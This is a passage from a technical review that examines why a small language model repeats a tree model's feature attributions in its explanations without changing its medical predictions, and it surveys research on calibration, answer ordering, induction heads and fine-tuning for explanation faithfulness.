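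| Language model's own verdict, based on the report | 0.875 | 0.426 |
| Each neural network alone | 0.872 to 0.879 | 0.497 to 0.527 |
| Average of the three neural networks | 0.886 | 0.536 |
| Full system with the fusion network | 0.888 | 0.541 |

The language model predicted far better with the networks' outputs than language models did with raw records. For readmissions, its AUROC was 0.799, compared with 0.583 from raw records. This is the opposite of shallow adoption, because predictions were very different when the outputs were supplied. But the prompts stated each network's risk score next to the SHAP values, and one example gives a patient's risk of death as "0.01 out of 1.0". A language model could achieve the whole improvement by repeating these scores. For deaths, the language model's own predictions were no better than the scores it received, since its AUROC was about the same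 as a single network's and its AUPRC was lower than that of any of the three networks.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the networks' outputs, because the version with raw records was a separate system with a different discussion procedure and no passages from the manual. A fair test would have kept everything else the same and removed the risk scores, the SHAP values, or both.

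The fusion network raised the AUPRC from 0.426 to 0.541, but this does not show that the report contained useful information that the language model had failed to turn into a good prediction. The fusion network also received the neural networks' internal representations, so it could have predicted well while ignoring the report. Averaging the three networks' outputs gave 0.536. Each of these AUPRC values had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the difference between the full system and the average is too small to credit the discussion with an improvement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the discussion with passages from the manual, the AUPRC was 0.506. They did not test the fusion network without any text.

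In one reported case, reviewers changed their assessments of a patient with end-stage kidney disease. One reviewer judged the risk of death moderate, another judged it low, and the third pointed to a dangerously low potassium level. The combined report concluded that the risk was high, and the first two reviewers then agreed. The patient died within a year of the last visit. The revision was right, but the reviewers may have accepted the report's conclusion without giving the potassium level any more weight. A single case can't show how often such revisions improve a prediction.

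### Stated and revealed trust in algorithms

How much a language model defers to advice may depend on whether the prompt attributes the advice to a person or a program. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared models' statements about the two sources with their choices between them. Their main experiments used eight models available in mid-2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B.

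They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight models rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" reduced the gap, and calling it an "LLM agent" widened it.

For six of the tasks, the models then had to bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm. The prompt listed ten past predictions by each, along with the true outcomes. One was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and each was the better predictor in half the trials. An unbiased model would therefore choose each about half the time. The models chose the algorithm in 69.9% of bets about student performance and 69.6% of bets about reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of bets and the cardiologist in 34.6%, and expressed no preference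 in the rest. When both predictors were algorithms, with names such as A and B, the models showed no consistent preference, so the words "expert" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

The models thus gave people higher trust ratings but bet more on programs. Part of this discrepancy may reflect the information in the two prompts, which differed along with the form of the answer. The rating prompt gave no evidence about either source, whereas the betting prompt gave a track record for both. Bo and colleagues followed two earlier studies of people and did not try to match the prompts.

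In January 2026 they repeated both experiments with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. Their regressions imply the following chances of betting on the more accurate predictor in a typical task:

| Models | When the expert was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
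| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models nearly always found the better predictor, and the remaining advantage for algorithms was borderline statistically significant. Their stated trust also changed. The average gap between their trust ratings for experts and algorithms was close to zero, but every model rated the algorithm higher more often than chance. They now stated a preference for algorithms more often than they showed one in their bets, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Results about deference can therefore become outdated within two years, and a model's stated trust in a source is a poor predictor of whether it will follow that source.

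Without worked examples, Qwen 2.5 7B mostly kept its own label when XGBoost disagreed. The 2024 results, which are the closer comparison for this small model from the same year, might have suggested that it would defer too much. A difference in setup could explain this. Qwen had a strong default answer and, as far as Dasula and colleagues report, no track record for XGBoost, whereas the models in the betting experiment had no answer of their own and could compare two track records.

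## Why the words can change while the answer stays

When given XGBoost's attributions but no examples, Qwen repeated about four of the five supplied features and still answered "no injury" for 287 of the 300 kidney patients. Dasula and colleagues think it lacked a mapping from features to a label, but other causes could produce the same replies. If Qwen committed to a label too early, reordering the reply would help, but a badly placed threshold would need a numerical correction.

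### A label written before the reasons

Qwen writes from left to right. It chooses each token, a word or part of a word, using only the text that comes before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A ranking that comes after the label cannot influence it. In the published example of *Jsonformer*, the program that enforced Qwen's reply format, the values follow the template's order. If the kidney study's template put the label first, Qwen generated "0" before it named any features.

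In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on school mathematics problems. It got only about 23% right when it had to give the answer before the working. The abstract calls this a 67% relative drop, but a chart seems to give the 67 in percentage points. They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which drafts the whole reply at once and settles the parts with the highest confidence first. LLaDA lost only about two points when the answer had to come first, because it could still settle the working before the answer. So Qwen's accuracy seems to have dropped because it had to commit to an answer early, not because the request was unusual.

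A judgement about a patient may not need intermediate results the way mathematics does. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) had three models stand in for people in an experiment about affordable housing, with no correct answers. The table shows how many of 360 choices differed from the ones the models made without any explanation.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
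|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |

Writing the explanation before the choice changed many more of Qwen's and Gemma's choices than writing it afterwards, and nearly all of those changes went in one direction. Phi-4 changed a fifth of its choices even when the explanation came afterwards and so could not have affected them, which means part of its shift must come from the altered request.

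Changing more answers does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro classify documents and quote the passages that supported the label. Averaged over five datasets, GPT-4 was right 85.2% of the time when it answered first and 82.2% when it quoted first. For Gemini, the figures were 82.0% and 81.1%. Qwen's task of naming five features is more like picking out quotations than working through a math problem, so writing the ranking first might not have made Qwen more accurate.

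Early commitment can explain why Qwen's own list had no effect on its label. It cannot explain why XGBoost's list had so little effect, because that list was in the prompt and so came before the label whatever the order of the reply.

A test would swap the order of the label and the ranking in the template and keep everything else the same. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) uses this control for questions about images. If the order explains why the labels stay the same, the attributions should change far more of Qwen's labels when the ranking comes first.

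### A default answer

Qwen's strong tendency to predict "no injury" may have hidden a response to the attributions, because a low probability of injury can rise a lot and still stay below one half.

Researchers can estimate such a default and remove it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled negative and positive, and then the text "N/A" in place of a third. A model without a default would have given each label a probability of 0.5, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 0.618. Their correction, called *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

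$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid\text{N/A})}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review a 0.58 probability of being positive and 0.42 of being negative. Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.94 for "positive" and 1.10 for "negative", so the label becomes negative. This moves the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues found that, with another prompt, a threshold of 0.68 would have made GPT-3 right on 94% of reviews.

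Suppose, using invented numbers for the kidney task, that Qwen gives an uninformative record a 0.04 probability of injury, and gives a certain patient 0.03 without the attributions and 0.15 with them. Both of the patient's probabilities are far below one half, so the label is "no injury" each time, and the reply looks like shallow adoption. Calibration divides each label's probability by the probability of that label for the uninformative record. The patient's label is then still "no injury" without the attributions (0.75 for injury against 1.01 for no injury), but it changes to "injury" with them (3.75 against 0.89).

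A default could also explain why the attributions had a larger effect on predictions when the prompt contained examples. Suppose the attributions add 1 to a patient's log-odds of injury. A patient at −3 moves to −2, which raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12 and does not change the label. If the examples have already raised every patient's log-odds by 2.5, the same increase moves this patient from −0.5 to 0.5, which raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62 and flips the label.

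Defaults of this kind are common. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found a moderate preference for "No" on yes-or-no questions across 12 open models. Their correction averages each answer's log-probability over a small labelled sample with equal numbers of each answer, then subtracts that average. On simple reading questions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions rose only from 86.6% to 88.7%, because it had much less bias to begin with. The Qwen model in the kidney study was also trained to follow instructions, which makes its uniform answers more surprising.

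Choosing a neutral input is difficult. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where a model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model tends to predict that the sentence answers the question, because the two texts are identical. A patient record filled with "unknown" would have a similar flaw, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so missing results can suggest good health. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), contextual calibration cut Qwen 2.5 7B's average zero-shot F1 from 30.2% to 5.8%, although those tasks had between four and 150 possible labels instead of two.

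Bhatt and Ivanova's method avoids the problem by using real cases, and 100 were usually enough. Dasula and colleagues had 8,000 labelled patients in their training set. But they would need a separate correction for each of their four prompts, because in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests a correction computed for one prompt format kept most of its benefit on another only about 10% of the time.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, with two labels, the usual corrections all compare the model's log-odds with a reference value. When that value is the same for every patient, the corrections move the threshold without reordering the patients, so they cannot change an AUROC computed from the model's probabilities. If a default toward one label concealed a useful response to the attributions, the attributions should raise the AUROC of Qwen's probabilities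 even where its labels stay the same. If the AUROC doesn't rise, no threshold will recover a benefit. An equal rise in every patient's log-odds would not count as a useful response, because it would show a reaction to the longer prompt rather than to the attributions.

### Copying is easier than inference

Transformers have parts that are good at repeating text from the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Suppose that XGBoost's list contains "urea nitrogen" and Qwen has just written "urea" in its own ranking:

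1. While the model processes the prompt, a head in an early layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "nitrogen" now records that "urea" came before it.
2. At the new "urea", a head in a later layer searches for positions that record the same word before them, and finds "nitrogen".
3. That head raises the probability of "nitrogen" as the next token.

The second head is the *induction head*. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process takes two layers because "nitrogen" and the second "urea" share no information until the first head has run. None of these steps requires information about what urea is.

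In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words or names by meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, Llama 2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate. With 32 such heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated exactly. Either kind of head could copy "heart failure" from XGBoost's list to Qwen's.

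These heads may also explain why Qwen kept most of the supplied features but little of their order. Token copying can finish a feature's name once the name has begun. But *Jsonformer* inserts its own punctuation and field names between features, and these probably did not match the supplied list, so Qwen had to choose the next feature some other way.

Learning a task from examples seems to depend on different heads, called *function-vector heads*, whose activity encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these heads by shuffling the answers in the examples, inserting a head's average activity from intact prompts, and checking whether the right answer became more likely. They then disabled function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector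 heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, provided that the main function-vector heads stayed intact.

This division fits the kidney results, in which attributions mostly changed Qwen's stated reasons and examples mostly changed its predictions. But neither team tested Qwen or used patient records, and the two kinds of head are not fully separate, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads were induction heads early in training.

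Garnelo and Czarnecki found a similar gap between copying and inference in a much stronger model working on tables. When they hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns, Claude Opus 4.6 found and copied it almost perfectly, but it predicted poorly when it had to combine many columns. They ruled out several simpler explanations for the poor predictions. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place did not help, and neither did asking for a quarter as many predictions at a time (63.1% correct, compared with 64.3%). Classes with no overlap helped Claude less than they helped any other method in the comparison. They do not claim to know the mechanism, and none of the 252 conventional models they tried matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions on the wider tables.

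The number of columns is a poor explanation for shallow adoption. XGBoost's list reduced fifty features to five signed numbers, which should help a model that struggles with wide tables. Ease of copying explains only why Qwen's words changed. A model that copies a feature's name can still use that feature in its prediction, so something else must have kept the label the same.

Disabling Qwen's copying heads would show how closely its wording and its labels are connected. If copying affects only the wording, the lists should match much less closely and the labels should not change. If the 13 flips also disappeared, the same heads were probably also carrying XGBoost's prediction to the label.

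### A list without a scale

The supplied list showed that high urea raises the risk, but not how high the risk must be to use the label "injury". The list also lacked the base value, but adding it would not be enough to set the right threshold, which depends partly on how common injuries are.

About one in ten hospital patients has an acute kidney injury, so the odds are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at a patient's record. If a patient's features multiply those odds by five, they become 5 to 9, a probability of 0.36, and the sensible label is "no injury". Dasula and colleagues used a sample in which half the patients had an injury, so the same features give odds of 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and the sensible label is "injury". They do not mention telling Qwen that half the patients had an injury. A model with accurate medical knowledge could therefore have answered "no injury" for many patients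 whom XGBoost flagged.

It should not have done so for all of them. If XGBoost gives a patient a probability above 0.90 in the balanced sample, that patient's probability would still be above one half in an ordinary hospital. XGBoost was over 85% confident about 105 of the 300 patients.

Other zero-shot predictions have the same weakness. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025) reports that the share of patients Llama 3.1 8B predicted would return to hospital was far from the true share, and suggests that the model could not learn the right proportion without labels.

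The four examples in the kidney prompt, two with an injury and two without, hinted at the balance between the two classes, but they can hardly have taught Qwen where the boundary lies among fifty features. Qwen still gained 19 points of accuracy from them, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed on most wide tables in Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiments, where it usually had over a hundred labelled rows. One difference is that Garnelo and Czarnecki numbered the columns instead of naming them, so Claude could not use knowledge of what they meant, whereas Qwen could read "urea" and "heart failure". This difference fits the cold-start interpretation of Dasula and colleagues.

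The gain may also depend on which examples came last in the prompt. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, reordering the same four film reviews changed a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%, partly because the model tended to repeat the most recent labels. Dasula and colleagues do not report trying more than one order.

One could test this cause by adding XGBoost's decision rule to the prompt, as suggested earlier, and stating how common injuries are in the sample.

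### Medical knowledge against the prompt

A prompt can contradict what a language model learned in training, which researchers call a *context-memory conflict*. *Task Matters* (2025) found that these conflicts made models perform worse on every kind of task except those that required no knowledge. Models relied more on what they had learned when the contradicting text was less plausible. Qwen might likewise have relied on its own assessment of a patient rather than XGBoost's.

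Most other evidence suggests that models readily follow their prompts over their own knowledge, so a model that ignores evidence in its prompt would be unusual. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models followed a fluent passage against their own knowledge 96% of the time. In the paper's own tests, four of five models followed a single passage in at least 94% of cases, even on the facts they were most certain of. But these experiments mostly asked for facts, and the passage contained the false answer. XGBoost's list did not include its prediction, so Qwen would have had to infer it.

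It is also unclear what the conflict would have been. The invented list from earlier, with high urea and heart failure raising the risk, is standard medicine. Qwen gave 99.9% of the shared features the same direction as XGBoost, which would be surprising if the conflict were over the evidence. Any conflict concerned the conclusion. Qwen may have treated each feature as raising the risk but still predicted no kidney injury because most patients don't get one. That is hard to distinguish from a default answer or a missing scale.

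Feature names prompt much of the prior knowledge a model uses, and that knowledge can help or mislead it. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, Qwen 2.5 7B had a zero-shot AUROC of 0.63 for company bankruptcies and 0.59 for loan repayments, but 0.43 for expiring licences, where its associations were misleading. Replacing the names with codes in both the record and XGBoost's list would therefore be a good test of whether medical knowledge kept Qwen's labels from changing, since "Feature 12 is high" has no apparent connection to kidneys. If it did, the attributions should now change more labels. If Qwen still answered "no injury" for nearly everyone, there would be some other cause.

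Looking inside the model may be less conclusive. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that attention heads favouring the prompt and those favouring stored knowledge can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. Disabling a single head would therefore not reliably show whether the answer came from the prompt or from stored knowledge.

### A small model with no room to reason

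Qwen 2.5 7B was a small model in 2024, and the reply format did not let it write out its reasoning, so a current model might do better. Larger models often change their answers when someone points out the relevant evidence. Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 and Gemini passages that human annotators had marked as supporting the correct label. Compared with ordinary few-shot prompting, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 94.7% on scientific claims and from 73.3% to 94.7% on health questions, and both models improved on four of the five datasets. However, such passages can come close to stating the answer, which makes them easier to use than a list of contributions.

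Size does not guarantee that a model's reasons match its predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 20 simple tables with two columns, each with 160 labelled points, and asked it to classify 40 more and state its rule, both in words and as a line of code. They compared the predictions and the rule with the true pattern:

| | Rule fits the data | Rule does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions fit the data** | 6 tables | 4 tables |
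| **Predictions do not fit** | 0 tables | 10 tables |

On four tables, Claude predicted well but described a plausible rule that would have produced a different boundary. It never stated a correct rule while predicting poorly, which would be the mismatch closest to shallow adoption. However, Claude was describing its own rule, not one supplied by another model. Where the rule and the predictions were both wrong, they may also have disagreed with each other, but the table does not show this. Running the stated rule on the 40 points and counting how often it matched Claude's predictions would show whether they disagreed, but Garnelo and Czarnecki used the code only to draw the boundary. Their prompt also listed the predictions before the explanation, so this experiment has the same ordering problem as the kidney study.

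Written reasoning has its own problems. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths among 3,228 patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the database in the kidney study. When gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, answered directly, its confidence ranged widely between 0.5 and 1. When it reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 0.9998. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it. The reasoning also tended to mention only the evidence for one outcome.

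Qwen3-14B, a newer relative of the model in the kidney study, had a calibration error of 0.583 when it reasoned in the standard way. Since most of these patients survived, an error that large means that it predicted death far too often. The older model defaulted to the good outcome, "no injury", while Qwen3-14B defaulted to the bad one, so a cautious bias towards good news cannot be general. Qwen3-14B's words and answers agree almost perfectly, but the agreement means little because the model no longer grades risk between patients. Asking it to consider the evidence on both sides improved its calibration slightly and left its AUROC about the same (0.755, compared with 0.760).

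A larger model could also change its labels for the wrong reason. In the betting experiments of Bo and colleagues, the newest models nearly always followed the more accurate predictor. A current model might infer XGBoost's prediction from the list and adopt it, which would end the mismatch only because the model deferred to XGBoost. Testing whether size helps a model use the reasons would require repeating the four kidney conditions with larger models from the same family and adding the controls with altered lists and with the prediction alone.

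### What the four kidney conditions can decide

As far as Dasula and colleagues report, all four conditions used the same model and reply format. Adding attributions changed at least 31 labels when the prompt included examples, compared with 13 when it did not. The order of writing and the model's size therefore can't fully explain why answers stay the same, because the same small model, answering in the same order, changed more labels when it had examples. Both may still have limited how many labels changed.

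A conflict over medical facts looks unlikely, because Qwen readily adopted XGBoost's directions. Copying would explain the stated reasons well, but not the labels. The best-supported cause is a default answer, since Qwen gave all 300 patients the same label when it had only their records. When given examples, it still flagged only 82 patients, although 153 had an injury.

The four conditions cannot show where that default came from. Qwen may have preferred the digit 0, expected kidney injury to be rare, or had no rule for turning the list into a label. The examples could have corrected all three at once, because they showed Qwen the digit 1, an even balance of outcomes, and how particular records relate to them. Three small changes to the zero-shot prompt with attributions would help to separate these possibilities:

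| Change to the prompt | Qwen prefers the digit 0 | Qwen expects injury to be rare | Qwen has no rule for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 now means injury, and 1 means no injury | Flags almost everyone | Flags almost no one | Flags almost no one |
| States that half the patients have an injury | Little change | Flags many more | Flags more, but not mainly the patients XGBoost flagged |
| States the total at which XGBoost predicts injury | Little change | Flags somewhat more | Labels largely follow the list |

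The last change would again need the verdict-only control. If Qwen has more than one of these problems, each change may have little effect on its own, and they would have to be tried together.

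## Training stated reasons and predictions to agree

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it might create a lasting connection between the model's stated reasons and its predictions. But training could have three different goals, and a model can achieve one without the others.

| Target of training | What would satisfy it in zero-shot Qwen |
|---|---|
| Stated importance matches the model's own influences | Stating that no feature changed the answer |
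| Influences match XGBoost's attributions | Responding to urea as strongly as XGBoost does |
| Predictions match XGBoost's | Giving XGBoost's label, for whatever reason |

Qwen could meet the first target without changing any prediction. To meet the second, its probabilities would have to vary between patients, but its labels might still not vary if its threshold stayed badly placed. Meeting the third would change the labels, but Qwen could still give reasons unrelated to them.

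### Matching explanations to a model's own influences

Admoni and colleagues trained for the first target, using multiple-choice questions and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and then writes five different explanations of its answer.
2. LIME estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, and to each explanation, from 500 altered versions of the question. The quantity it tracks is the log-probability of the whole text, $\sum_t \log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$.
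3. A rank correlation compares the contributions to the answer with the contributions to each explanation.
4. The explanation with the highest correlation becomes the preferred one, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the parameters so that the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected text.

The method compares the words that influenced the explanation with those that influenced the label, whether or not the explanation mentions them. In the kidney study, a ranking copied from XGBoost's list would depend mostly on that list. If Qwen's label depended on something else, the correlation would be low, so the method could in principle detect shallow adoption.

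These are the average correlations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions:

| Model | Before training | Trained model explains the original model's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |

The original model made the predictions in the middle column, so training can't have changed them. The larger model still achieved most of its gain there by writing different explanations. The smaller model improved only when it also gave the answers, so training must have changed what influenced those answers, even though the preference pairs differed only in their explanations.

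Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.3% to 69.7% for the larger model and from 67.1% to 66.1% for the smaller one. Admoni and colleagues do not report how many answers changed.

Percentages make the gains look larger. On a set of easy science questions, the correlation for the larger model's worst explanations rose from −0.019 to 0.018, which Admoni and colleagues describe as nearly doubling, though both values mean practically no relationship. They also tried the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the kidney study. The correlation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087 for its worst explanations and from 0.3698 to 0.3702 for its best. These changes are far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.003 that they give for Llama, and they show no real effect, although the paper says the trends hold for Qwen.

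Training on the preferred explanations without the rejected ones lowered the larger model's average correlation from 0.182 to 0.107, so imitating well-matched explanations was not enough to raise it.

A more serious difficulty is that models trained with one attribution method improved little when judged by another. Besides LIME, Admoni and colleagues used layer integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Over 10,880 questions, the two methods picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. They conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. A higher score under one method is therefore weak evidence that an explanation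 has come closer to what influenced the answer.

The scores were also nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so a well-matched explanation is no sign that a prediction is correct.

### Penalising the wrong influences

An older approach acts on the influences directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained small neural networks that gave no written reasons. For each case $n$, an annotator could mark a feature $d$ as irrelevant by setting $A_{nd}=1$. Training then minimised

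$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class. The middle term pushes the *input gradient*, the rate at which the log-probabilities change as a feature changes, towards zero for each feature the annotator has marked. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms are about the same size. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger, the labels have no real effect on training and the network does no better than guessing.

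With two classes, the gradient in the middle term equals $(1-2p)$ times the feature's effect on the log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of one class. The penalty therefore weakens as $p$ approaches one half, where a small influence can most easily flip the predicted label.

It still worked well in their experiments. In one, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. When the penalty covered the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal images. In another experiment, they attached measurements of iris flowers to a table of tumour measurements. Removing the flower features from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made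 almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

Removing the features confirms that these changes in influence are real. But the method only trains a network to ignore certain features. Ross and colleagues did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. XGBoost's attributions would supply those sizes, but matching them would need a different penalty. A language model also reads words, and "high" can't change gradually into "normal", so one would have to take gradients with respect to the numbers that represent the words inside the model.

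### When a teacher's explanations help a student

Training on explanations can also help with the third target, matching another model's predictions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained student models to predict a teacher's outputs. The students saw the teacher's explanations during training but not during testing, so an explanation could not help just by revealing the answer.

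One study compared two ways of training a student model on a teacher's explanations. The first penalises the student when its attention weights differ from the words the teacher marked. The second trains the student to mark those words itself as a second task. In one experiment, the teachers were people who had labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that mattered. With 600 reviews, the student's accuracy was 75.5% without explanations, 81.5% with the attention penalty and 75.2% with the marking task. With 1,200 reviews, the figures were 81.1%, 84.0% and 82.5%. Learning to point out the teacher's reasons helped less than changing how the student weighted the text, although attention weights are only a rough guide to how much each word influences a prediction.

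Pruthi and colleagues also tested a deliberately empty explanation that revealed the label exactly, by marking the first tenth of a review if the teacher's verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. With a model as the teacher, 1,000 reviews and the attention penalty, this explanation lowered one student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, because the student had learned to attend to meaningless words.

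The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew. In question answering, the best use of explanations added 7.9 points of F1 with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. Dasula and colleagues had 8,000 labelled patients, so attributions might add little to what a language model could learn from the outcomes alone.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models and got a less encouraging result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate three larger models' answers to questions about short passages. In some versions, they also trained it on a sentence putting a feature attribution into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the quoted sentences. Compared with training on answers alone, adding this text changed the share of exactly matching answers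 to new questions by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training on the larger model's step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points when that model was Llama and 3.3 when it was Mistral.

The quoted sentences had seemed much more useful in a prompt, where they improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the same models' answers by 10 to 17 points. But the prompt that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini omits the passage. Part of the gain probably came from facts in the quotation, since even randomly chosen sentences added about 4.5 points for one of the models. The student could already read the passage, so a quotation gave it less new information.

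### Distilling trees into language models

Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSS*, started from a single decision tree, whose path for a case is a short list of conditions such as "glucose > 127.5". For each training case that the tree got right, GPT-4.1 wrote step-by-step reasoning that followed the path to the correct label. Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B to write the reasoning and the label. They also gave GPT-4.1 the path in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The table shows accuracies in percent:

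| Method | Home loans | Diabetes | Credit risk | Alzheimer's | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree alone | 78.5 | 76.6 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with reasoning | 80.6 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reasoning and the path | 80.1 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen trained on labels | 80.3 | 73.6 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen trained on reasoning without paths | 78.0 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
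| Qwen trained on reasoning with paths | 82.3 | 81.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 78.7 |

Adding the path to GPT-4.1's prompt clearly helped on one dataset and made little difference or did harm on the others. Yi and colleagues conclude that a model has to internalise the paths through fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning also gave Qwen hundreds or thousands of known outcomes, and GPT-4.1's prompt did not state what the tree predicted at the end of the path. GPT-4.1 was therefore in much the same position as Qwen when it was given XGBoost's list but no examples.

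The better comparison is between the versions of Qwen, where training on paths beat training on labels by 2.2 points for Alzheimer's disease and 1.1 for loan default, the only two datasets with more than 100 test cases. Part of this gain might come from leaving out the cases the tree got wrong, many of which may have been unusual or mislabelled. Training on labels alone for the remaining cases would test this. When Yi and colleagues replaced the feature names with placeholders, accuracy fell to about that of the tree, so leaving out those cases probably isn't the whole explanation. Adding artificial cases that followed the same paths raised the diabetes accuracy further, to 85.7%.

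In one case, the fine-tuned model corrected the decision tree instead of deferring to it. The patient was a 23-year-old woman with high glucose, severe obesity and high blood pressure. The tree's path through these conditions ended in the wrong label, "non-diabetic". The language model repeated every condition on the path, explained why each raised the risk, and predicted diabetes. Yi and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often the model corrects the tree.

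*BoostLLM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used XGBoost's decision paths as a second version of the input when fine-tuning a language model. The method trains a sequence of small add-on modules, each correcting the errors of those before it, as in boosted trees. With 128 labelled examples, Qwen3-4B had an average precision of 74.8 over nine datasets after ordinary fine-tuning, 78.8 after boosted fine-tuning, and 79.7 when it also received the paths. XGBoost alone scored 78.5. Most of the gain came from the training procedure, and less than one point came from adding the paths. The model still received the paths when it made its predictions, so it may not have learned to predict without them.

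Other work trains models on richer evidence or on attributions themselves. *TLRD* (2026) has a stronger language model write rationales from a dataset's statistics and a few similar cases, and reports that putting this evidence in the prompt improved models' predictions even without training. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) added a SHAP objective to the training of a small network for tables. The network's average AUROC was 0.848, the same as that of a comparable network trained without the objective. The network is not a language model, but this result and the small accuracy changes in the Llama experiments both suggest that better explanations need not come with better predictions.

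### The proposal to train confidence

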